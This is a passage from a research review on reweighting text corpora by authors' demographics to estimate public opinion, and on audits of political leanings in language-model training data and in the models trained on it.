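The calculation in the example is called poststratification. It divides the population into *J* cells, such as women under 30 with a degree. If *Nⱼ* is the number of people in cell *j* and *ȳⱼ* is the share of support among the corpus's authors in that cell, then

estimate = Σ *Nⱼȳⱼ* / Σ *Nⱼ*

This is the same as weighting each author by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the corpus. In the example, a graduate's document has a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and a document from group B has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the document from group B counts six times as much.

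Unequal weights make an estimate noisier. By a common approximation, weighted documents carry as much information as (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² unweighted ones, so the 100 documents in the example carry as much as 50. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of public preferences about AI regulation, had this problem in India and South Africa. Few people with little education had answered, so those who did received large weights, which widened the margins of error. Some preferences were statistically significant without weights but not with them.

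Analysts often know how many people are in each age group and how many have degrees, but not how many are in each combination. Raking needs only the separate totals. It adjusts the weights to match the population's age totals, then adjusts them again to match its education totals. The second adjustment slightly disturbs the age match, so raking repeats both steps until both sets of totals fit.

Choosing the number of cells involves a trade-off. The writers in a narrow cell are more likely to resemble the rest of that cell, but there are fewer of them. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) deals with this by estimating all the cells together. It first fits a regression such as

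P(*yᵢ* = 1) = logit⁻¹(*α* + *a*[ageᵢ] + *b*[educationᵢ] + *c*[countryᵢ])

where *yᵢ* is 1 if author *i* supports the position and logit⁻¹(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Each age group has its own value of *a*, and the model assumes that these values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a variance estimated from the data. It treats *b* and *c* in the same way. The regression predicts support *θⱼ* for every cell, and the second step uses those predictions in place of the raw averages:

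estimate = Σ *Nⱼθⱼ* / Σ *Nⱼ*

The normal distributions let small groups borrow strength from the others. This is easiest to see with a single set of groups, where the estimate for a group of *nⱼ* authors is approximately

*θⱼ* = (*nⱼȳⱼ*/*σ*² + *ȳ*/*τ*²) / (*nⱼ*/*σ*² + 1/*τ*²)

Here *ȳ* is the overall average, *σ* is the standard deviation of views within a group and *τ* is the standard deviation of the groups' averages. Suppose overall support is 50 percent, *σ* is 0.5 and *τ* is 0.1. If three of a group's four authors support the policy, the model estimates the group's support at 53 percent, because four people are weak evidence that the group is unusual. If 300 of 400 do, the estimate is 74 percent. With several traits, the model moves its estimate for a small cell toward the level that the cell's age, education and country predict.

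### Xbox players and the 2012 election

The best-known success of MRP with a badly skewed sample is a forecast of the 2012 US presidential election. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, polled Xbox users during the 45 days before the election, conducting 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people. Men made up 93 percent of the sample but 47 percent of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65 percent of the sample but 19 percent of voters. The raw responses pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

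The researchers divided the electorate into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. That left about two respondents per cell, so they relied on the regression to make up for the sparse data. On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 percentage points from the result. The average error across the states and Washington, D.C. was 2.5 points. For women aged 65 and over, who are unlikely to use games consoles, the estimate was 49.5 percent, against 48.5 percent in the exit poll.

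A corpus analyst would lack much of what made this reweighting work. The players answered the same question and reported their own traits, including their party and previous vote, which predict a person's next vote very well. An earlier exit poll of about 100,000 voters also showed how common each combination of traits was.

### Inferred traits on social media

Later studies had to guess people's traits, as a corpus analyst would. In *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019), Wang, Hale and colleagues built a model that works in 32 languages and uses the names, biography and picture on a Twitter profile to infer the user's age and gender, and whether the account belongs to an organisation. They applied it to 3.2 million users in 30 European countries and used the results to estimate each region's population.

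Population estimates made without demographic traits were wrong by 88 percent on average. Using the inferred combinations of age and gender reduced the average error to 54 percent. When the researchers also gave the model census counts for each combination and switched to a logarithmic scale, the error fell to 33 percent, though they could not separate the effects of the two changes. For countries that the model had not seen in training, the same method had an error of 81 percent. Each country's users are skewed differently, so weights learned in one country may not work in another. This is a serious problem for a corpus from more than a hundred countries, few of which have good data on who writes online.

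Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, tested whether reweighting makes predictions about places more accurate. They used the tweets of 6.06 million people in 2,041 US counties to predict each county's deaths from heart disease, suicides, life satisfaction and share of adults in poor or fair health. Without any correction, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.640 with the official or survey figures. Standard reweighting mostly made them worse:

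| Traits used for reweighting | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.640 |
| Gender | 0.641 |
| Education | 0.648 |
| Income | 0.599 |
| Age | 0.487 |
| All four, with raking | 0.541 |

Giorgi and colleagues found two causes. First, models that infer a trait from text tend to give estimates too close to the average of their training data. In the typical county, the study's model put the median age of Twitter users at 22, whereas national surveys implied about 29. The few people it classified as old received very large weights. Second, some counties had only about 100 users, so many age and income brackets were nearly empty.

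Their remedies were to stretch the inferred traits until they matched national surveys of Twitter users, merge brackets with fewer than about 50 people, and add a few imaginary users in the same proportions as the population. For example, if a bracket holds 10 percent of a county's residents but only one of the county's 100 users, that user's weight is 10. Adding ten imaginary users, one of them in the bracket, cuts it to 5.5. With all three remedies, the average correlation rose to 0.677, and the share of the variation in life satisfaction that the model explained rose from 0.19 to 0.29. The researchers chose the settings that performed best on these four outcomes, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

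### A language model as the pollster

*PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) comes closest to what an analyst would do with a corpus today. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Cerina had OpenAI's GPT-4o read the profiles and recent posts of about 1,050 users of X (formerly Twitter). The model inferred each person's age, sex, ethnicity, income, 2020 vote and current choice of candidate, and Cerina then applied MRP. To avoid polling only people who talk about politics, he found half of the potential sample members through trending topics. He also used the model to screen out organisations and bots.

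The final poll identified the winner in 50 of 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.), though assuming that every state would vote as it had in 2020 would have got 45 right. The typical error in the gap between the two main parties was 7.3 points, but about 3 points in the seven closest states. The poll's 90 percent intervals contained only 61 percent of the results. Cerina attributes much of the error to MRP itself, because borrowing strength pulls the most one-sided states toward the average. He also warns that language models rely on stereotypes when they infer traits, which exaggerates the differences between groups, as in the worked example.

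As of December 2026, no published study appears to have reweighted a pretraining corpus to match a human population. Several have done parts of the job:

- *Data Caricatures* (2025) ran a classifier for African American Language over C4 and samples of other corpora. Speakers of the dialect judged a selection of the C4 texts, and the paper weighted their judgments by how common each range of classifier scores was in the whole corpus. The arithmetic is poststratification, but the target is the corpus.
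- *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) labelled authors by gender, race and religion for a collection of books. For the 2000s, the collection had a 92 percent overlap with Books3, a collection used to train language models. White, male and Christian authors predominated.
- *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) averages the opinions of demographic groups by their share of the population, but a language model generates the opinions.

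### Can an analyst tell who wrote a page?

How well a program can infer a trait depends heavily on the trait.

| Trait | Inferred from | Performance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Profile text and picture | F1 of 0.92 | Wang, Hale and colleagues |
| Person or organisation | Profile text and picture | F1 of 0.90 | Wang, Hale and colleagues |
| Age, in four brackets | Profile text and picture | F1 of 0.43 | Wang, Hale and colleagues |
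| Age, in years | Words in posts | Correlation of 0.86 | Giorgi and colleagues |
| Education, in three levels | Words in posts | F1 of 0.53 | Giorgi and colleagues |
| Income | Words in posts | Correlation of 0.41 | Giorgi and colleagues |

Random guessing would score 0.21 on the four age brackets. Human annotators also found age hard. Their agreement score on the same profiles was 0.57 for age, compared with 0.81 for gender. Newer language models would probably do better on most of these traits, but they can't infer what a page doesn't show, and a typical web page has no profile, picture or second post by the same writer. *AboutMe* doesn't infer race or gender, because people state them less often on their "about" pages and the labels might be wrong.

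Inferring a trait from the same text that expresses the view is circular. In the extreme case, a classifier labels every supporter of the policy a graduate and every opponent a non-graduate. If graduates make up 40 percent of the population, the reweighted estimate of support is then 40 percent, regardless of how many documents support the policy. Wang, Hale and colleagues used only profiles, partly to avoid this kind of contamination. A corpus analyst could infer traits from an author's other pages, or from an "about" page, and exclude the document that expresses the view.

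Country is probably the most practical trait to start with, since Lucy and colleagues have shown how to label it for most websites that have an "about" page, and population figures exist for every country. But the resulting groups are very large, so an English-language blogger in Lagos would have to represent many Nigerians who never write in English.

### Groups that write little or nothing

Poststratification needs at least one author in every cell, and in practice many. The Xbox sample was only 7 percent women, but it was large enough to include thousands of them. A corpus of English web pages contains nothing by people who write only in Setswana, or by people who have never been online, however many pages the analyst collects.

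MRP can produce a figure for an empty cell, based on the cell's other traits. Cerina used it this way for combinations of traits that his sample of X users lacked. The prediction may be reasonable if the missing people differ from the rest mainly in traits the model includes. It fails when being absent is itself related to the view. Goel, Obeng and Rothschild suggest in *Online, Opt-in Surveys* that an online poll may be unable to measure how many people use the internet, whatever the statistical method. A corpus has the same problem with attitudes to technology, privacy and schooling.

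The analyst can at least calculate how much the people missing from the corpus could change the estimate. If a quarter of the population writes nothing and reweighted support among the rest is 52 percent, support in the whole population could be anywhere from 39 to 64 percent. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the people who write nothing.

### Do writers resemble the rest of their group?

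Even with perfect labels and no empty cells, the method assumes that the people in a group who wrote about a question hold the same views, on average, as those who didn't. Applying the earlier formula for selection bias within each group gives the error that remains after reweighting:

remaining bias ≈ Σ *Pⱼ* × Covⱼ(*π*, *y*) / meanⱼ(*π*)

where *Pⱼ* is group *j*'s share of the population and the covariance and mean cover only the people in that group. Reweighting removes differences between groups but does nothing about differences within them. In the worked example, the second factor is 0.10 for group B and zero for group A, so the remaining bias is 0.6 × 0.10, or 6 points.

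The Xbox data show that this assumption can fail even with detailed demographic cells. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) first adjusted the answers for demographics alone, then also for party, which removed much of the apparent movement in the polls. Few people had changed their minds, but Democrats and Republicans had become more or less willing to answer as the campaign went on. Political writing probably follows a similar pattern. After a scandal or a court ruling, one side may post far more than usual, and a corpus reweighted by age and education would then show a shift in opinion even if nobody had changed their mind.

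Adding party to the cells fixed the problem in the Xbox data because players had reported their own party. Few web pages state their writer's party, and guessing it from the text leads to the circularity described above. This is the method's hardest assumption to defend for a corpus, and only outside evidence can test it.

### Checking against surveys

That evidence comes from survey anchors, questions on which a representative survey has already measured opinion. The Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel is one source for the United States. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses OpinionQA, a set of questions derived from that panel, and compares answers by party, education and religion. The World Values Survey covers dozens of countries, with questions about religion, family, work and politics. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*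 (2025) breaks that survey's answers down by age and education. Both papers evaluate language models, but an analyst could use the same survey answers to check a corpus. The analyst would need each group's full percentages, because the majority answer, which the first paper uses, is the same whether 51 or 95 percent of the group chose it.

An analyst can also use an anchor to adjust an estimate. In the worked example, writers in group B were 10 points more supportive than group B as a whole. If 55 percent of group B's writers support a second policy that no survey has covered, the analyst could subtract the same 10 points and estimate that 45 percent of the whole group supports it. This only makes sense if the gap is similar from one question to the next. The analyst should check this by fitting the adjustment on some anchor questions and testing it on others. Whole topics should be held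 out at a time, because an adjustment fitted on one question about gun laws will probably work on another even if it fails on other topics. If the reweighted and adjusted figures come no closer to the held-out surveys than the raw shares do, there is no reason to trust them on questions without a survey.

Corpora could well fail this test, as unweighted Reddit posts did when Borenstein and colleagues compared them with questionnaires across countries. Reweighting those posts by age and education would help show whether the mismatch came from who uses Reddit or from how people express themselves there.

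Surveys also contain errors. Goel, Obeng and Rothschild put 49 questions on social and political attitudes to about 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They compared the answers with those from two respected surveys, the General Social Survey and Pew's telephone polls.

| Comparison | Median difference |
|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, unadjusted, and the two surveys | 9.1 points |
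| Mechanical Turk, adjusted by raking, and the two surveys | 8.7 points |
| Mechanical Turk, adjusted by regression and poststratification, and the two surveys | 7.4 points |
| General Social Survey and Pew | 8.6 points |

The last row covers only the 12 questions that both surveys asked. On the six questions common to all three sources, the adjusted Mechanical Turk poll differed from Pew by 5.8 points and the General Social Survey differed from Pew by 5.5. The two surveys worded their questions differently, asked them at different times and used different methods (one in person, the other by phone). So an 8-point gap between a corpus estimate and a single survey is not necessarily due to error in the corpus estimate. It is safer to judge the corpus by its average error over many anchors, and to use more than one survey where possible.

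The adjustment also helped much less here than in the election forecast, even though the Mechanical Turk workers had reported their own party, ideology and previous vote. Most questions about a corpus's values resemble these attitude questions more than a choice between two candidates. Recruiting more workers would not have helped much either, since the error levelled off well before the sample reached 1,000.

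### The objection to profiling authors

To reweight a corpus in detail, an analyst would have to infer traits such as age, income, religion and politics for millions of writers who never agreed to it. Someone who blogs anonymously about an illness may have good reasons for keeping those things private. The resulting file would be valuable to advertisers, scammers and governments, whatever its original purpose.

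Tools for inferring authors' demographics already exist. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave language models only the usernames of X accounts. The models looked up the accounts and inferred their owners' age, gender, social class and politics with reasonable accuracy. Their guesses about gender and politics were biased on test accounts with few posts, so the people who reveal least may be the most likely to be mislabelled. Alizadeh and colleagues recommend that developers restrict this ability in public products and keep controlled access for research.

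Analysts can reply that the text is public and that they publish only averages. Giorgi and colleagues released their data by county and withheld every estimate about an individual. Borenstein and colleagues went further and attributed values only to whole communities. Publishing averages protects people from readers of the study, but not if someone steals or demands the underlying file. Analysts can reduce that risk by inferring only coarse traits, such as country, and deleting the labels once they have computed the group averages.

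Asking people is better where possible. Alizadeh and colleagues checked their models' predictions against an earlier survey in which about 1,900 people had reported their own traits and volunteered their Twitter usernames. A similar panel could ask a representative sample of adults for their opinions and for links to anything they had published online. Its members would have consented, and researchers would not need to infer their traits. The panel would also include people who have never posted anything, so researchers could directly measure how far writers differ from the rest of their group.

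## Political stances in open corpora and in models trained on them

The two fullest audits of opinion in open corpora both concern politics, and neither corrects for who wrote the text. Ceron and colleagues sorted documents from six training sets into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Xu and colleagues measured the opinions in five corpora on 32 US Supreme Court cases. Both teams then questioned models and found that the models' answers resembled the opinions in the text. This resemblance is real but is weaker evidence than the correlations suggest. The estimated size of the corpora's left lean also depends on an error rate that nobody has measured.

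### Counting left and right

Ceron and colleagues chose Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three families of models whose training data don't overlap. For Olmo 3, they could also examine the midtraining data and two post-training sets, one of example answers and one of better answers paired with worse ones.

| Training data | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
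| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 (1.73–1.82) |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3 midtraining) | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 (1.59–1.73) |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 (2.17–2.38) |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 (2.45–2.66) |
| Example answers (Olmo 3) | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 (5.75–6.90) |
| Preference pairs (Olmo 3) | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 (4.17–4.80) |

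On average, 5.4 percent of the documents in the first four sets have a political leaning, compared with 2.5 percent in the post-training sets. The intervals are narrow because the samples are large, but they account only for sampling error, not for labelling mistakes.

Two open-weight language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled the documents. When one model labelled a document left- or right-leaning and the other labelled it neutral, Ceron and colleagues kept the political label. When one chose left and the other right, they used Gemma's label. Keeping the political label over the neutral one catches more political text but also produces more false positives. They accepted this because they planned to run a second classifier, for stances on particular policies, that could remove the mistakes.

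They tested the pair on 2,923 news articles, where it found 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. On 145 political documents from Dolma, it found 81 percent of the left-leaning documents and 89 percent of the right-leaning ones. It missed a larger share of the left-leaning documents in both tests, so correcting only for missed documents would raise Dolma 3's left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to between 1.9 and 2.25.

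### Could false labels produce the lean?

False alarms could push the ratio the other way. About 94 percent of Dolma 3 is neutral, so mislabelling even a small share of neutral documents as left-leaning would add many to the left-leaning count. If the corpus is balanced, and the classifier never labels a neutral document right-leaning or confuses left with right, it is easy to calculate what share of neutral documents it must mislabel as left-leaning to produce the published figures.

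| Step | Using the web test | Using the news test |
|---|---|---|
| True right-leaning share (2.17% divided by the share found) | 2.44% | 2.89% |
| Correct "left" labels, if just as many documents lean left | 1.97% | 1.71% |
| "Left" labels left over (3.84% minus the line above) | 1.87% | 2.13% |
| Left over, as a share of neutral documents | 2.0% | 2.3% |

If the classifier wrongly labelled about one neutral document in fifty as left-leaning and none as right-leaning, a balanced corpus would look like Dolma 3. False "right" labels would cancel some of this effect. If the classifier also labelled 1 percent of neutral documents right-leaning, the false "left" rate would have to be 2.8 percent to produce the same result.

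The same calculation, using the web test, gives rates between 1.4 and 3.0 percent for the other five training sets. A false "left" rate near 2 percent everywhere would therefore account for most of the pattern, including the much higher ratios in post-training data. When a training set contains little political text, the same number of false "left" labels makes up more of the total. The ratio of 6.28 in the example answers may mean that they are more one-sided than web text, or only that they contain less political text.

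Neither test shows whether the real rate is near 2 percent. Ceron and colleagues left neutral documents out of the web test because they could not be sure that a text with no stance on their eight policies was free of ideology. They also chose documents to annotate by their similarity to statements about those policies, so the set does not resemble a random sample of the web. The news test did include neutral articles, but its error rate does not apply to web text.

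Reading 200 Dolma 3 documents labelled left-leaning and 200 labelled right-leaning would take a few days and could settle much of this. If the corpus is balanced and the assumptions above hold, about half of the left-labelled documents and hardly any of the right-labelled ones should turn out to be neutral.

The labels from the stance classifier, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, are some evidence against a balanced corpus. In RefinedWeb, it labeled 7,057 stances left-wing and 3,098 right-wing, a ratio of 2.28, which is almost the same as the ratio of left-wing to right-wing documents. In the Pile, the ratio is 2.55 for documents and 2.16 for stances. If the first classifier's false alarms had created the whole lean, an accurate stance classifier would have marked most of them neutral, and both ratios would have fallen to about 1. This evidence is limited because one document can contain several stances,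 and because language models tend to make the same mistakes, so the stance classifier may have repeated some of the first classifier's.

As a check, Ceron and colleagues classified documents by the political leaning of the news outlet that published them, and again found mostly left-leaning documents. Left-leaning outlets published 85.9 percent of the flagged documents from rated American outlets in RefinedWeb, 84.6 percent in Dolma 3 and 79.9 percent in Dolmino 3.

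But 74 of the 94 outlets were classed as left-leaning, so they would have supplied 79 percent of the documents even if every outlet had supplied the same number. The labels are also coarse. An outlet counts as left-leaning if it had more left-leaning than right-leaning articles, so a newspaper with 80 neutral articles, 11 left-leaning and 9 right-leaning is in the same group as a campaigning site.

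The outlet check makes it likely that slanted news in these corpora comes mostly from outlets left of the American centre. It can't measure how often the classifier misread blogs, church newsletters or company pages, where a 2 percent error rate would affect the stance counts most. The check and the counts together make perfect balance unlikely, but the true ratio in Dolma 3 could still be well below 1.77.

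Even an exact ratio of left- to right-leaning documents would not show whether the corpus over-represents the left. An equal split is a convenient baseline, but no survey has found that English speakers divide evenly, and the answer would depend on which country's definition of the centre was used.

### Eight policy issues

A stance on a named policy is easier to interpret than a general leaning. Ceron and colleagues scored each training set's stance on eight policies, from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour). On 200 hand-labelled documents, their stance classifier averaged 78 percent precision and 84 percent recall. The scores below, for two of the corpora, are calculated from its counts.

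| Policy | Includes | Left-wing position | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | Climate action, limits on emissions | Support | +0.59 | +0.54 |
| Liberal society | Minority protections, gender equality | Support | +0.52 | +0.51 |
| Expanded social welfare | Public healthcare, pensions | Support | +0.36 | +0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | Trade, alliances, global institutions | Support | +0.21 | +0.17 |
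| Restrictive migration policy | Border control, deportation | Oppose | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | Policing, surveillance | Oppose | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy | Budget cuts, debt reduction | Oppose | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy | Free markets, privatisation | Oppose | −0.49 | −0.47 |

Every score leans left, though only slightly on migration and policing. The two columns correlate at 0.997, and the average correlation across all pairs of the four pretraining and midtraining sets is 0.96. Ceron and colleagues conclude that developers' filtering choices have little effect on which way a corpus leans politically. Those choices do affect how strongly it leans. On liberal economic policy, for instance, the scores of RefinedWeb and the Pile differ from Dolma 3's by a factor of about two.

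The agreement could also come from shared data and labelling. All these corpora draw on Common Crawl, and the same classifiers labelled them all, so a constant lean in the classifiers would appear in the results for every corpus.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a separate audit of C4, had a language model label text on 15 political topics while adopting a range of personas. It found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but fairly balanced text on economic topics. In the table above, though, free markets are among the most one-sided subjects. Both results could be right, since the topics and methods differ, but the evidence for a left lean is stronger on social questions than on economics.

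The policy categories group together some people with different politics. A libertarian who attacks government surveillance counts as left-wing for opposing "law and order", and a conservative who wants more free trade counts as left-wing for supporting part of an "open foreign policy". The leaning classifier has a similar problem with other countries' politics, because its prompt defines left and right by the viewpoints of American Democrats and Republicans. Indian politics under Narendra Modi, a common topic in the documents it labelled, does not divide along the same lines.

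A single axis also cannot represent people who are left-wing on some questions and right-wing on others. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) scores models separately on economic and cultural questions, citing political scientists who find that two dimensions describe the American public better than one. Someone who wants generous pensions and much less immigration would be on the left of the economic scale and the right of the cultural one. Ceron and colleagues left documents with such mixed views out of their web test, so the classifier's accuracy on them is unknown. The method also discards centrist text, although centrism is a political position.

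Stances on eight policies cannot represent a corpus's values in general. Ceron and colleagues took the issues from questionnaires designed to show voters in seven European countries how parties differ, so they can choose one. Two neighbours could disagree on all eight policies and still agree that people should keep promises and care for their children. An audit limited to these policies would miss that agreement and make the corpus look more divided than its writers are.

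### Do the models match?

To measure the models' stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from the same questionnaires. One was that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week. They wrote each statement in six ways, combined each version with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for 2,160 answers per statement. A score near zero means a model switched between agreeing and disagreeing. They then correlated each model's eight policy scores with those of its training data.

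| Model | Compared with | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after training on example answers | Example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after training on preference pairs | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, final version | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
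| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average is 0.88, but five of the seven rows are versions of Olmo 3. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers. The intervals are wide because each correlation is calculated from only eight points.

The way the policies are worded also makes high correlations easy to get. Support is the left-wing position on four of them and the right-wing position on the other four, so a corpus and a model that both lean left on every policy will have positive scores on the same four and negative scores on the rest. If a model leaned left on every policy, but with the sizes of RefinedWeb's eight leanings shuffled at random among them, its correlation with RefinedWeb would still average about 0.8. The 0.88 for Falcon 2 is therefore good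 evidence that the model and the corpus lean the same way, but poor evidence that the model leans furthest where the corpus does.

Reversing the scores on four policies, so that a positive number always means left, would remove this effect. RefinedWeb and the Pile still correlate at 0.98 after this change, so the wording does not explain their similarity. Ceron and colleagues report the models' correlations only using the original coding.

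The correlation between a model's stances and a corpus's also cannot identify which corpus the model learned from. Because RefinedWeb and the Pile are so alike, Falcon 2's correlation with the Pile must be between 0.84 and 0.91, even though the Pile was not part of its training data. Nor does the correlation measure how strong the stances are. A model whose score on every policy was twice the corpus's would have a correlation of 1, despite being much more partisan.

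### Supreme Court cases

Xu and colleagues added a comparison with surveyed opinion, which Ceron and colleagues did not make. In the survey, between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans said whether they agreed with each of 32 Supreme Court decisions, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to rate the documents retrieved from the corpora, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's on 60 documents. The correlation between two human annotators was 0.76 on 20 of those documents.

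Two versions of OLMo, the first generation of Ai2's models, correlated with Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57 across the 32 cases, with approximate 95 percent intervals of 0.36 to 0.80 and 0.28 to 0.77. Neither version correlated significantly with the public as a whole, Democrats or Republicans. Using a test for correlations that overlap, as these do because they share the same model's answers, Xu and colleagues confirmed that both OLMo models and GPT-4o were closer to Dolma and two other corpora than to any of the human groups.

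Xu and colleagues could pair only the OLMo models with their actual training corpus. They used public approximations for Llama 3, T0 and BLOOMZ, and the training data for GPT-4o and Google's Gemma are unknown. GPT-4o's political stances still correlated significantly with those in Dolma. Either its corpus resembles Dolma, which is plausible because developers rely heavily on Common Crawl, or something else made both lean the same way.

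The other models fit the general finding less well. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance. It also rated the documents, so its own leanings may have raised its correlation with RedPajama. T0 correlated significantly only with the general public. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with any of the three corpora that came closest to the other models.

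Some individual corpus scores look odd. The 456 Dolma documents on whether state prosecutors could obtain Donald Trump's tax records averaged 1.51 out of 5, close to "strongly against" the Court's decision, although the Court had sided with the prosecutors and 61 percent of the public agreed with it. The wording of the prompts may explain this. Xu and colleagues' example prompt asks whether a document supports letting governments ban handguns, but the Court had ruled against such a ban, and they don't say whether they reversed the scores in such cases. Failing to reverse them would usually weaken a real correlation, so the problem casts more doubt on single cases than on the overall result.

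The models' political stances match the training text more closely than they match surveys, which is unsurprising because people who write about Supreme Court cases are not a representative sample of the public. This doesn't show that the models adopted these views because the text contained them, which only experiments that change the training data can test.

### What post-training adds

The two studies disagree about post-training data. Ceron and colleagues found correlations of 0.93 and above between Olmo 3 and its post-training sets. Xu and colleagues looked for the same link in the first OLMo models and found no significant correlation. But only 15 of their 32 cases had any relevant documents in the example answers, and only 10 had any in the preference data. A correlation has to exceed 0.51 to be significant with 15 cases, and 0.63 with 10. They could easily have missed a link as strong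 as the one they found with Dolma, so their result is little evidence that no link exists.

The high correlations in Olmo 3 don't show that post-training shaped its politics, because its pretraining and post-training data lean the same way on all eight policies. A model that learned everything in pretraining would match both. Ceron and colleagues take the small rise in correlation from 0.91 to 0.96 as a sign that the match exists before post-training. The model's stances get stronger afterwards, but some of the increase may come from clearer answers, since base models follow instructions badly and answer inconsistently.

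Some of the political text in post-training may come from refusals to write demeaning content. One common topic in Olmo 3's example answers has the keywords "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful" alongside "user", "request" and "assistant", which look like they come from such refusals. A classifier that defines a liberal society by minority protections would probably count these replies as support for one, though the developer may have included them to prevent insults rather than to take a political side.

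*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven base models from developers in the United States, France and China with their chat versions, using multiple-choice questions in three languages. It concluded that geopolitical bias arises in post-training and that the language of the question can amplify it. This need not contradict Ceron and colleagues, because attitudes to foreign powers may have a different origin from attitudes to pensions. The test may also have missed leanings that the base models had already learned, since base models can handle multiple-choice questions poorly.

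*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found evidence for both stages in Olmo 3 itself. Training on example answers roughly doubled the share of the paper's tests that showed bias, to 35.8 percent, and the two later stages raised it to 51.5 percent. Most of the increase was in what the paper calls "shallow" bias. "Deep" bias was largely present after pretraining and changed little afterward.

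## Does the frequency of a view predict that a model endorses it?

A model endorses a view when it gives that view as an answer without attributing it to anyone. The correlations Ceron and colleagues found on policy issues show that a model and its corpus can lean the same way, and Waight and colleagues showed that extra pretraining on state media can change a model's answers. Neither result shows that the frequency of a view in a corpus predicts whether a model will endorse it.

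The case for such a prediction has three premises:

1. Pretraining teaches a model the statistics of its text.
2. A view that is more frequent in the text therefore becomes a more probable continuation.
3. An assistant's answers reflect those probabilities.

If all three hold, the more frequent view is the one the assistant is more likely to endorse.

### What training rewards

That models learn the statistics of their text follows from how pretraining works. Suppose the words "The council should" lead to "close the high street" in a share *f* of cases in the corpus and to "leave it open" in the rest. If the model gives the first continuation a probability of *p*, its average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

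loss = −*f* log *p* − (1 − *f*) log(1 − *p*)

The expected training loss is lowest when *p*, the probability the model gives a view, equals *f*, the view's frequency in the training text. If 70 percent of the text favours closure, the ideal model gives closure a probability of 70 percent, and a higher probability would increase the loss.

The model's answers can still be more one-sided than its probabilities. A developer who samples answers at random will get closure 70 percent of the time, while one who always takes the most probable answer will get it every time. Many systems sharpen the probabilities before sampling, which gives a result in between. Squaring and rescaling them, for instance, raises the share for closure to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84 percent. A model can therefore look more partisan than its corpus even if it has learned only what the corpus contains.

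Language models tend to reproduce text and facts more readily when they appear more often in the training data. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) found that Pythia-12B completes word sequences more easily the more often they occur in the Pile. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, across languages and from early in training.

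But models learn more than frequency. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with the correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would prefer the correct solution half the time. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred it 59 percent of the time, while models with 26 million or fewer did no better than chance. This is probably because one rule produces all the correct solutions, whereas a model has to memorise each random error separately.

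Opinions can't be checked against a set of correct answers, but people argue for some more consistently than others. If everyone who wants a street closed gives the same reason, and opponents give forty unrelated reasons, a model may learn the supporters' position more easily even when each side writes the same amount. Nobody seems to have tested this with opinions.

### How well exposure predicts judgments of popularity

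The largest direct count of exposure comes from Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train Olmo 3 and counted how often the names of people, places, organisations, works of art and products appeared. From a random 5,000 names of each type, they kept the 200 with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest, 2,000 in all. They then asked two Olmo models which of two names of the same type was more popular, and turned the answers into a ranking.

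The table gives rank correlations with exposure, averaged over the five types. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

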